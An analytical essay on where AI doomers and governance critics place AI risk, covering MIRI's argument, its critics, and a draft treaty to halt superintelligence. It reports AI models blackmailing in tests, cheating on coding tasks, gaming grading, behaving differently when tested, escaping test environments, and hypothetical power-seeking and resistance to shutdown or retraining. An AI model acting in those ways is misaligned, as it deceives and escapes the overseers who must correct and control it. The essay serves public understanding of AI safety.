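# Where AI doomers and governance-focused critics place the danger of AI, and what follows for policy

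## What "doomer" means, and what it is to locate a risk

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what makes it dangerous. One group, whom journalists and opponents often call "doomers", thinks the machines themselves are the threat. They think that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build AI far more capable than people, it will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. Governance-focused critics place the main danger in the companies and governments that own AI, profit from it, use it and write the rules for it. Members of both groups ask for regulation, often in similar words, so the disagreement is easy to miss.

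Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It does not exist yet, and some critics reject the idea as incoherent. Researchers usually expect it to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do whatever people can do. They worry most about it arriving through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build their own successors faster than people can check the results.

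Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems. One can occur without the other. A chatbot that flatters its users when its makers wanted it to inform them is misaligned, but the makers can still retrain it or switch it off. Doomers fear a system that has the wrong aims and that nobody can switch off.

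P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or comparably permanent ruin. Estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess."

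Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some of it comes from people answering different questions. One person counts only extinction, while another includes the collapse of civilisation. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on extinction. A forecast for the next decade is also not comparable with one for the world after somebody builds superintelligence. Polling does not solve these problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, recalls a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put 5% on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The answer rose to 10% when the question was about humans losing control of AI, even though that is just one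 way AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The numbers are probably best read as a rough sign of how worried someone is.

A person's P(doom) also doesn't show what they are afraid of. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "doom" covers outcomes as different as people turning powerful AI into a weapon and AI slipping out of human control. Two people can both answer 10% and have different disasters in mind.

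### Three senses of "doomer"

The word is no tidier than the number. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page on an explainer site for newcomers, separates three views that can earn someone the label:

1. Extinction from AI is plausible enough to take seriously and to give something up to prevent. Many AI researchers and policy analysts think this, and so do heads of the leading AI companies.
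2. Extinction from AI is highly probable, though still worth trying to prevent. This is the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone.
3. Extinction from AI is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is pointless. Climate "doomers" are often fatalists of this kind. Among people who worry about AI, the type is uncommon.

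People have also applied the word more loosely, to the belief that AI will doom artists to unemployment and even to the belief that AI is doomed to stay weak. Others call anyone gloomy about technology a doomer, but that sense fits badly here because many AI doomers are optimistic about technological progress in general and make an exception for AI.

Most people who get the label don't want it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, reports that many people called doomers would rather be called AI safety advocates. According to Gizmodo, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, called the word "kind of insane" because the chief executives of the AI companies say much the same things in public. No substitute has caught on. Rob Bensinger has proposed names based on P(doom): "AGI risk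 fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from about 20% to 80% and "AGI-grim" above that. He has separate names for views on whether and when to build AGI, since "doomer" tends to blur the odds of doom with views on policy, though the two are separable. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on their book's website, that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Someone could accept that argument and still think survival very likely.

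From here on, "doomer" has only the second sense: someone who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment unless governments or developers stop its development or sharply slow it. Because the prediction is conditional, a doomer who expects governments to step in may give a modest P(doom), and one who campaigns for them to do so is not a fatalist. The word "probably" makes some people hard to classify. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% makes him a doomer in the first sense but not the second, but he has also said that his own impression is above 50% and that he gives the lower figure to allow for what other people think.

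### From the 2023 statement to the Coxon resignation

I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, but the idea reached a wide public only in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Signing it commits a person only to the first sense of "doomer". The statement gives no cause or remedy, so a signatory might have had engineered plagues or a runaway machine in mind. Critics quickly objected, among other things, that the warning diverted attention from harms already under way and that it suited the companies.

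The mood then shifted more than once. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. By that December, according to Obsolete, the doomers were on the defensive, after many users had found OpenAI's GPT-5 a letdown and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." The mood turned again in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

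On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that the safety work at the two companies is genuine but inadequate to the pressure it operates under, that researchers see the hazard but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had no shares whose value he might have been trying to raise.

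People had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who stayed agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he rated the risk from existing models as low but worried about rapid advances and self-improvement. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that nobody can yet align such systems dependably and that present techniques can at most "nudge AIs towards better behavior."

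Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement or an Anthropic forecast, and The Next Web rightly adds that plenty of serious researchers give far lower ones. It also doesn't make him a doomer as defined above, since "above 10%" falls well short of "probably". What he wrote about having a plan may be more informative than the number, because a company's head of alignment science is well placed to know whether it has one.

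The post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Leike's very similar post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests two reasons for the gap other than a better argument. The first is that Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills, which made them more receptive to the warning. The second is that beliefs can spread through what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, where a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence of whether the warning is true.

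Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause development. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that President Trump attacked Anthropic and resisted a slowdown, even as heads of AI companies were asking for one. The argument continued in November, when the Center for AI Safety led a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking, timed for the day before the company went public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

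### Three questions inside "where is the risk?"

Was Coxon warning about a technology or about companies? His post supports either reading. In his account superhuman AI is the thing that might kill people, and a race between private firms is the reason nobody stops. What he wants is a coordinated slowdown, which The Rundown AI quotes him as saying may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." These are answers to different questions, which "where is the risk?" runs together:

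1. What would produce the harm?
2. What would have prevented it?
3. Where is it best to act?

Suppose a dam bursts because its concrete was weak, and the water floods a village. An honest inspector or a drier winter would have prevented the disaster. For the next dam, the best place to act may be the planning office that lets people build houses downstream. An engineer who blames the concrete and a reformer who blames the inspector need not contradict each other.

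A doomer thinks the harm would come from a misaligned superintelligence. Not building it would prevent the harm, and so would solving alignment, which nobody has done. Doomers want government to act, because if one company stops alone, its rivals will carry on. A governance-focused critic thinks the harm comes from people and institutions, either because owners and officials do harm with AI or because competition pushes everyone towards an outcome that nobody chose. This critic would act through institutions too, and thinks accountable ones would prevent the harm. The two therefore largely agree on where to act but give opposite answers about where the harm comes from.

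The second question causes the most trouble because it has too many correct answers. If a superintelligence killed everyone, sufficiently competent governments could have banned it beforehand. That isn't enough to make bad governance the danger, because by the same reasoning an asteroid strike is a governance failure if a better space programme would have deflected the asteroid. A definition of "governance" that covers everything anybody could have done is too broad to locate a risk.

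### Two imagined cases

A better way to tell the camps apart is to fix one suspect and leave the other alone.

- Case A: developers and governments are honest, competent and accountable, and they build ever more capable AI with present methods.
- Case B: AI does exactly what its operators want, and companies, governments and laws stay as they are.

Doomers expect disaster in A. They think nobody knows how to give such a system the aims its makers intend, however well-meaning those makers are. Governance-focused critics see most of the danger in B, where the AI works and the problem is who controls it and what they want.

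Case A assumes that the machine gets built, because the case is meant to test whether the project is dangerous, not whether governments would stop it. One might object that a competent government would never let anyone build a machine likely to kill everybody. Many doomers would agree, which is why they ask for a ban. But the assumption isn't far-fetched, because competent people acting in good faith have misjudged risks before, and experts' estimates of this one range from almost nothing to near certainty.

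Case B doesn't require anyone to act maliciously. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which engineers at the University of California, Davis developed in the 1950s. The machine was very productive, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford it, and the rest could not compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The example shows that a machine can do serious harm while working as intended. It can't show how large such harm might get with AI, so the critics have to argue that separately.

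Deliberate misuse also belongs in case B, because an AI that designs a pathogen at a terrorist's request is obeying its user. Many people's P(doom) therefore includes some risk from case B, which is another reason not to read a high number as a doomer's view of the technology.

Each side can also doubt that the other's case will arise. A doomer may say that B is not currently possible, because present methods do not produce AI that reliably does what its operators want. A critic may say that superintelligence is not coming, or that accountable developers would notice a faulty system and withdraw it. Some writers fear both cases, while accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, fear neither.

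*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represents those who fear extinction, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents the accelerationists. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical AI scholars, who study present harms such as surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. The most useful difference between the texts is in who ends up with power. In MIRI's, whoever controls a superintelligence gains a short-lived advantage, after which the systems themselves hold the power. In DAIR's, existing elites keep and extend their power unless communities resist.

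The map uses one text per camp, so it can't show disagreements within a camp, and it leaves out people who fear both cases. It also conflates two senses of "doomer". Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", yet they report that MIRI demands international coordination and a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, which would be pointless if catastrophe were inevitable.

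Other writers divide the field into near-term harms and long-term risks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping those labels because many leading experts now think the decisive systems may arrive within years. The two cases do not depend on dates. Someone who fears that a company will one day use an obedient superintelligence to take over a state is worried about case B, even though the event is extreme and in the future.

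Asking for regulation does not make someone a governance-focused critic, since only the accelerationists on the three-way map oppose it. MIRI wants governments to halt AI development or strictly control it, and the critical scholars' outlook has informed the European Union's AI Act. Someone who wants regulation has answered the third question, about where to act, but not the first. People who fear earthquakes want building codes, but they don't think poor governance causes earthquakes. Coxon's temporary ban on improving capabilities would be about as strict a regulation as the industry has ever faced, and its purpose would be the same if Anthropic belonged to the state or to its users.

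## The doomer case that the technology itself is the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think that honest, competent developers would kill everyone by accident. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the argument famous, and MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that the institute put on its website in February 2025, gives much the same reasoning with fewer parables. The argument has four premises:

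1. Training selects for behaviour and does not let developers choose a system's goals.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and resist correction.
3. A superintelligence could defeat human opposition.
4. Nobody can undo the first failure at that level, so developers would have to succeed after practising only on weaker systems.

If all four hold, the builder's identity and motives make no difference.

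MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Fairly ordinary doubts about each premise lead to a much lower number. Someone who gives each of the four premises 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). To reach 90% this way, the premises have to average more than 97% each. This arithmetic doesn't refute MIRI, because there may be other routes to the same disaster. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thought Yudkowsky and Soares had proved "a fair bit less" than they state. The reviewer agrees with about half of what they say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years.

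### Training rewards behaviour, and goals are a by-product

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by gradient descent rather than by hand. They start from random weights, measure how badly the model did on some examples, and shift every weight slightly towards values that would have done better. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the weights, L is the loss (a score of how bad the outputs were), ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

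The training loss depends only on what the model does. Developers can't add a term for the model's goals because nobody knows how to identify them from its billions of weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares training to growing a plant, which a gardener can do with water, soil and sunlight while knowing very little about DNA.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs strange goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, they use squirrels to explain why. Squirrels that hoarded nuts survived more winters, so natural selection produced squirrels with a compulsion to hoard rather than squirrels that understand winter and plan for it, because the compulsion was much easier to evolve. People similarly crave sugar because sweetness used to go along with nutrition, and the craving stopped serving its purpose once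 people invented junk food. An AI might come to crave whatever went along with high scores in training, and once it was smarter and had more options, those cravings would no longer lead it to do what its developers wanted.

Doomers also have an argument that doesn't rely on biology. In training, doing what helps the user often earns the same score as doing what makes the user say the model helped, so the data can't distinguish the two goals. They think chatbots flatter people because the models learned something closer to the second goal.

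Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the comparison between AI training and evolution. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer, but their objection is good. Natural selection can change an animal's behaviour only through its genome, which holds little information and nothing that the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. That makes it more like an upbringing than like evolution, and the results of an upbringing are fairly predictable. Someone raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also corrects the evolution analogy, comparing developers to breeders who pick the traits they want.

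A better analogy doesn't remove the ambiguity in the data, though. Precise control over every weight makes a model better at whatever earns high scores, so if the raters reward flattery, the model gets better at flattery. The upbringing example also allows for many failures, since cultures that condemned moneylending still had moneylenders.

Yudkowsky and Soares take several incidents as signs that AI models have alien drives. An Anthropic model resorted to blackmail in a test, another regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human vices, which the models presumably picked up from human writing, and that such behavior is rare. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that this missed the point, since a single human who became superintelligent would probably be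 dangerous too.

Barnett and colleagues' larger complaint is that no observation could count against the theory. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk is weak evidence about a system that developers repeatedly trained to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by that standard, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, and most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. They argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

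The critics have a point about "most possible goals", a phrase MIRI relies on heavily. Training doesn't choose goals at random, so the number of bad ones is little guide to which one a system will get. But the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. "These systems are friendly" and "these systems act friendly until they can win" predict the same behaviour until a system can win, so ordinary use of chatbots can't show which is true. The book's strong claim, that the goals of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, goes well beyond the evidence. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that developers can't currently check what goals a system has. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team studying the inner workings of neural networks, said in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to treat progress in his field as a sign that the problem was under control.

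### Almost any goal makes power useful

In *Instrumental Convergence*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how anyone could predict the conduct of a system whose goals are unknown. However much ultimate goals vary, the useful steps towards them are much the same, just as almost every driver has to stop for fuel, whatever the destination. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it was part of MIRI's thinking long before chatbots. The institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), citing a 2008 paper by Omohundro, already included the idea that more resources help with nearly all goals.

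By goal-oriented behaviour MIRI means only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome. Stockfish, the top chess program, behaves like this without wanting anything in the human sense. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another plan. Now suppose that a much more general system pursues some outcome as persistently and also has an accurate picture of its own situation:

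- If people switch it off, it probably won't bring the outcome about. Plans in which it stays on therefore score better, and nobody has to program in a survival instinct.
- If people retrain it to pursue something else, the original outcome also suffers, so plans that prevent retraining score better too.
- More computers, money and influence make almost any outcome easier to reach.
- People could build a rival superintelligence with other goals, which gives the system a reason to stop them.

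An AI could do all this without malice. MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. Humans need air, water, food and a tolerable temperature, and an AI that had no use for humans could take or spoil all of these as it expanded its industry.

How much of this follows depends on the system's goals. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk, concludes that advanced AI is likely to seek power in dangerous ways "under certain assumptions". An important one is that the system cares about outcomes far beyond its current task. An assistant whose only aim is to book a flight by noon gains very little by taking control of the airline. Even when power would be useful, a system might not seek it, because it could have an aversion to deceiving people that outweighs the benefits.

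MIRI answers that the market is pushing developers away from harmless AI. Companies want systems that can carry out projects lasting months, and a system can't do that unless it works around obstacles and keeps going. MIRI therefore thinks the same machinery makes a system both useful and dangerous, so developers would praise a behavior as "good hustle" in one setting and fear it as power-seeking in another. This seems right about the need for persistence, but it is less convincing about how far a system would go, because people often finish long projects without trying to remove everyone who might interrupt them.

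Some optimists also argue that a superintelligence would trade with us. They cite the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party would gain more by taking what the weaker one has. After the invention of the car, for example, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

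### A superintelligence would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine advanced AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do almost 200 years of thinking in one week. MIRI expects such a nation to beat us because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat a medieval one.

Thinking is only part of research, as MIRI admits. A car that goes 100 times faster doesn't make a shopping trip 100 times faster, because of the traffic and the time in the shop. Experiments would slow fast thinkers down in the same way. MIRI replies that people learn to need fewer tests when each one takes a lot of time or money. Software developers at Google try out several designs a day, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations, and a very fast mind would approach every project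 as the probe designers do. That would help, but nobody knows how much, and the benefit probably differs a lot between fields such as software and biology.

The comparison with chess has a similar gap. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, asks people to picture the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than we do. But chess starts with equal armies, while humanity would start with all the factories, power stations and weapons. Even in chess, a grandmaster who starts a queen ahead can beat a far stronger engine. A doomer would reply that we are unlikely to keep our lead, because companies build AI to affect the world and give it the access it needs to do so.

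Paul Christiano describes a way humans could lose to AI that needs no new technology. In one of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing its power. This is easier to believe than a war between humans and AI, because human factions already fight each other with far less encouragement than an AI could give them.

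Many people find the whole story incredible. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the heading "Really? Really?" and the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment, brings about an age of cures and plenty, and then exterminates humanity because people have become an obstacle. Pinker observes that 2027, which the forecasters had called the single most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he adds that their median dates were later. He was already sceptical of such scenarios in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

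Pinker is right to be wary of a story with so many details, since each one makes the whole story less likely. That is a reason to doubt this ending, but the general claim that a superintelligence would win doesn't depend on it. Someone who plays Stockfish can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves, and MIRI likewise says that nobody can foresee the specifics. But this leaves very little to check. A reviewer for Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

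### The first failure is the last one

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence, because developers can test their ideas only "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Carlsmith (2024) makes this more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* by tying the critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try.

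Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses the Mars Observer as its example of a problem with only one try. The $813 million probe left Earth in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it would have entered orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. A slow leak during an eleven-month flight through vacuum is hard to discover on the ground, and nobody could go and fix the probe after it lost contact.

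Barnett and colleagues don't see why there should be a sharp line between before and after. They place Microsoft in the middle of a long continuum, since nobody could easily switch it off but it also couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through many such stages, at which people will notice problems and correct them. They also note that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a theoretical breakthrough. OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it.

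Christiano and Samuel Marks have made similar objections over the years, and the discussion under Yudkowsky's post is largely about whether they had understood him. One commenter on *Irretrievability* puts the reply well with an analogy. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob tells her that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but doesn't answer her question. Similarly, everybody agrees that developers learn something from weaker systems, but the disagreement is about whether they learn enough.

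MIRI argues that an AI system's good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, because a system with no real chance to take over is in a different situation from one that has such a chance. You can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Gibbs reports Christiano saying that AI systems can already become aware that someone is testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. That undercuts the test-and-patch method of Barnett and colleagues, which depends on systems behaving in tests as they would in real use.

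Dangerous behaviour does seem to show up before systems are good at it, as it did in the break-outs of 2026. Barnett and colleagues would expect such early warnings, and the smooth continuum they describe looks more likely than a sudden jump. But even on a continuum, a system or group of systems could at some point win for the first time, and neither side has good numbers on how far the lessons from earlier stages would carry over.

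### Why it would not matter who builds it

According to MIRI, everyone dies if superintelligence is built, whether by a company or a military, in a democracy or a dictatorship. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals and, unlike an ordinary weapon, give its owner no advantage, so MIRI thinks there is nothing to win in a race to build one. Public ownership would change who gives the orders, but government engineers would still use gradient descent and be unable to check what goals the system had learned.

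MIRI's reasoning is partly about institutions. One of its three reasons for expecting AI to have the wrong goals is that the companies aren't taking the problem seriously. It accuses them of using safety work as a "fig leaf" against regulation, and it recalls that OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. A governance-focused critic could make the same complaint, but MIRI also doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few people can tell a good solution from a bad one and many others have an incentive to oversell their own. MIRI calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". Better institutions could therefore help in principle, but MIRI thinks the work might take several generations of researchers.

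The conclusion that it doesn't matter who builds the system also depends on the premises being nearly certain. If the chance of disaster is 60% with a reckless builder and 30% with a careful one, it matters a great deal who builds the system, although 30% would still be an appalling risk. People who think the premises are only likely should care about both the technology and who builds it, and most pessimists outside MIRI seem to be in that position.

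### Pessimists who need less of the argument

Christiano is the clearest example. While at OpenAI he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told his audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die in the process.

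His numbers are also lower than MIRI's. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if the AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government at one in three within a year, if nobody slows down. If the 10% and the one in three cover the same twelve months, they imply about a 30% chance that such a system, once built, would take over within the year. Some of those systems would arrive late in the year and might act after it ended, so the chance that such a system ever takes over could be higher. Even so, he doesn't seem to think that disaster follows almost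 automatically once one exists.

He reaches that conclusion from weaker premises, without an analogy with evolution or the claim that most possible goals are lethal. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his worry that training rewards models for scoring well when it should reward them for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He expects better grading to work for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution in time. MIRI considers that hope a gamble, since the systems doing the research would already have to be trustworthy.

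Geoffrey Hinton bases his argument mostly on what we don't know. At the same event, according to Field, he said that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. This view doesn't require believing that alignment is nearly impossible, only that nobody has yet shown how to do it. His public estimate of 10% to 20% is far below MIRI's.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is closer to MIRI on the odds. In 2024 he put the chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity at 70%, though he may have changed his mind since. But *AI 2027*, on which he was lead author, has a second ending in which the leading company slows down, brings in outside researchers and gets an AI that does what its overseers want. The outcome in that story depends on what the builder does, which Yudkowsky and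 Soares would consider far too hopeful. Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander has given estimates between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker.

These differences affect what each person asks for. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He told Patel that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, after which the companies could not risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. A company could meet this condition, whereas MIRI's premises rule out any that it could meet soon.

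### From the premises to a worldwide halt

If superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it, it doesn't help to license responsible developers, nationalise them, or make sure a democracy builds it first. MIRI wants nobody to build superintelligence until there is at least a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. It also wants governments to prepare an "off switch", the legal and physical ability to shut down advanced AI projects anywhere. MIRI would not consider rules in the United States and a few allied countries enough, so even the bill before the US Congress to outlaw superintelligence would be only a first step.

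In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team argue that a halt has to be worldwide. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

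Their case for the agreement is more modest than the book's. They share MIRI's pessimism about alignment, but they argue that even a much smaller risk, 10%, would justify a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument with 5%. Hinton's estimate is at least 10%, and so is Christiano's for a takeover. But a halt lasting decades would also give up whatever cures and wealth more capable AI might bring, and someone who puts the risk at 1% or thinks a shorter pause would be enough could reasonably reject the agreement.

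#### What the draft would limit

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a run uses. It sets two thresholds:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.

Training runs below 10²² FLOP would face no restrictions on scale. People could keep using existing models, including ones whose training went over the limit. The upper threshold is low, at about a quarter of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would need.

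A limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴ is 81), and anyone could then train it without asking permission. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

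That is why the draft also restricts research. It would ban work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here. AI ability grows with both computing power and better algorithms, so if only one were limited, the other could still increase it. The research restriction is also probably the hardest part to write into law, since a paper on making training cheaper can come out of almost any area of computing.

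#### How anyone would check

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other states. Neither trusts the other, so each would verify compliance for itself. Verification would rely mainly on tracking chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, intelligence services, inspections and whistleblowers.

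Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could cheat a little, but it could not secretly train a large model on that hardware before better methods reduced the computation needed.

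Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to see whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for visits. Governments would check on research by interviewing the people with the relevant skills, who probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands, and by protecting whistleblowers. The monitored training runs would have to use approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

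#### What would happen to violators

Inspections catch secret violations but don't stop a state that breaks the rules openly or never signs. For such states, the draft calls first for export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then for diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the state's AI project. The wording is broad enough to cover sabotage and military force, and Scher and colleagues compare such action to past interventions against states that violated arms-control agreements.

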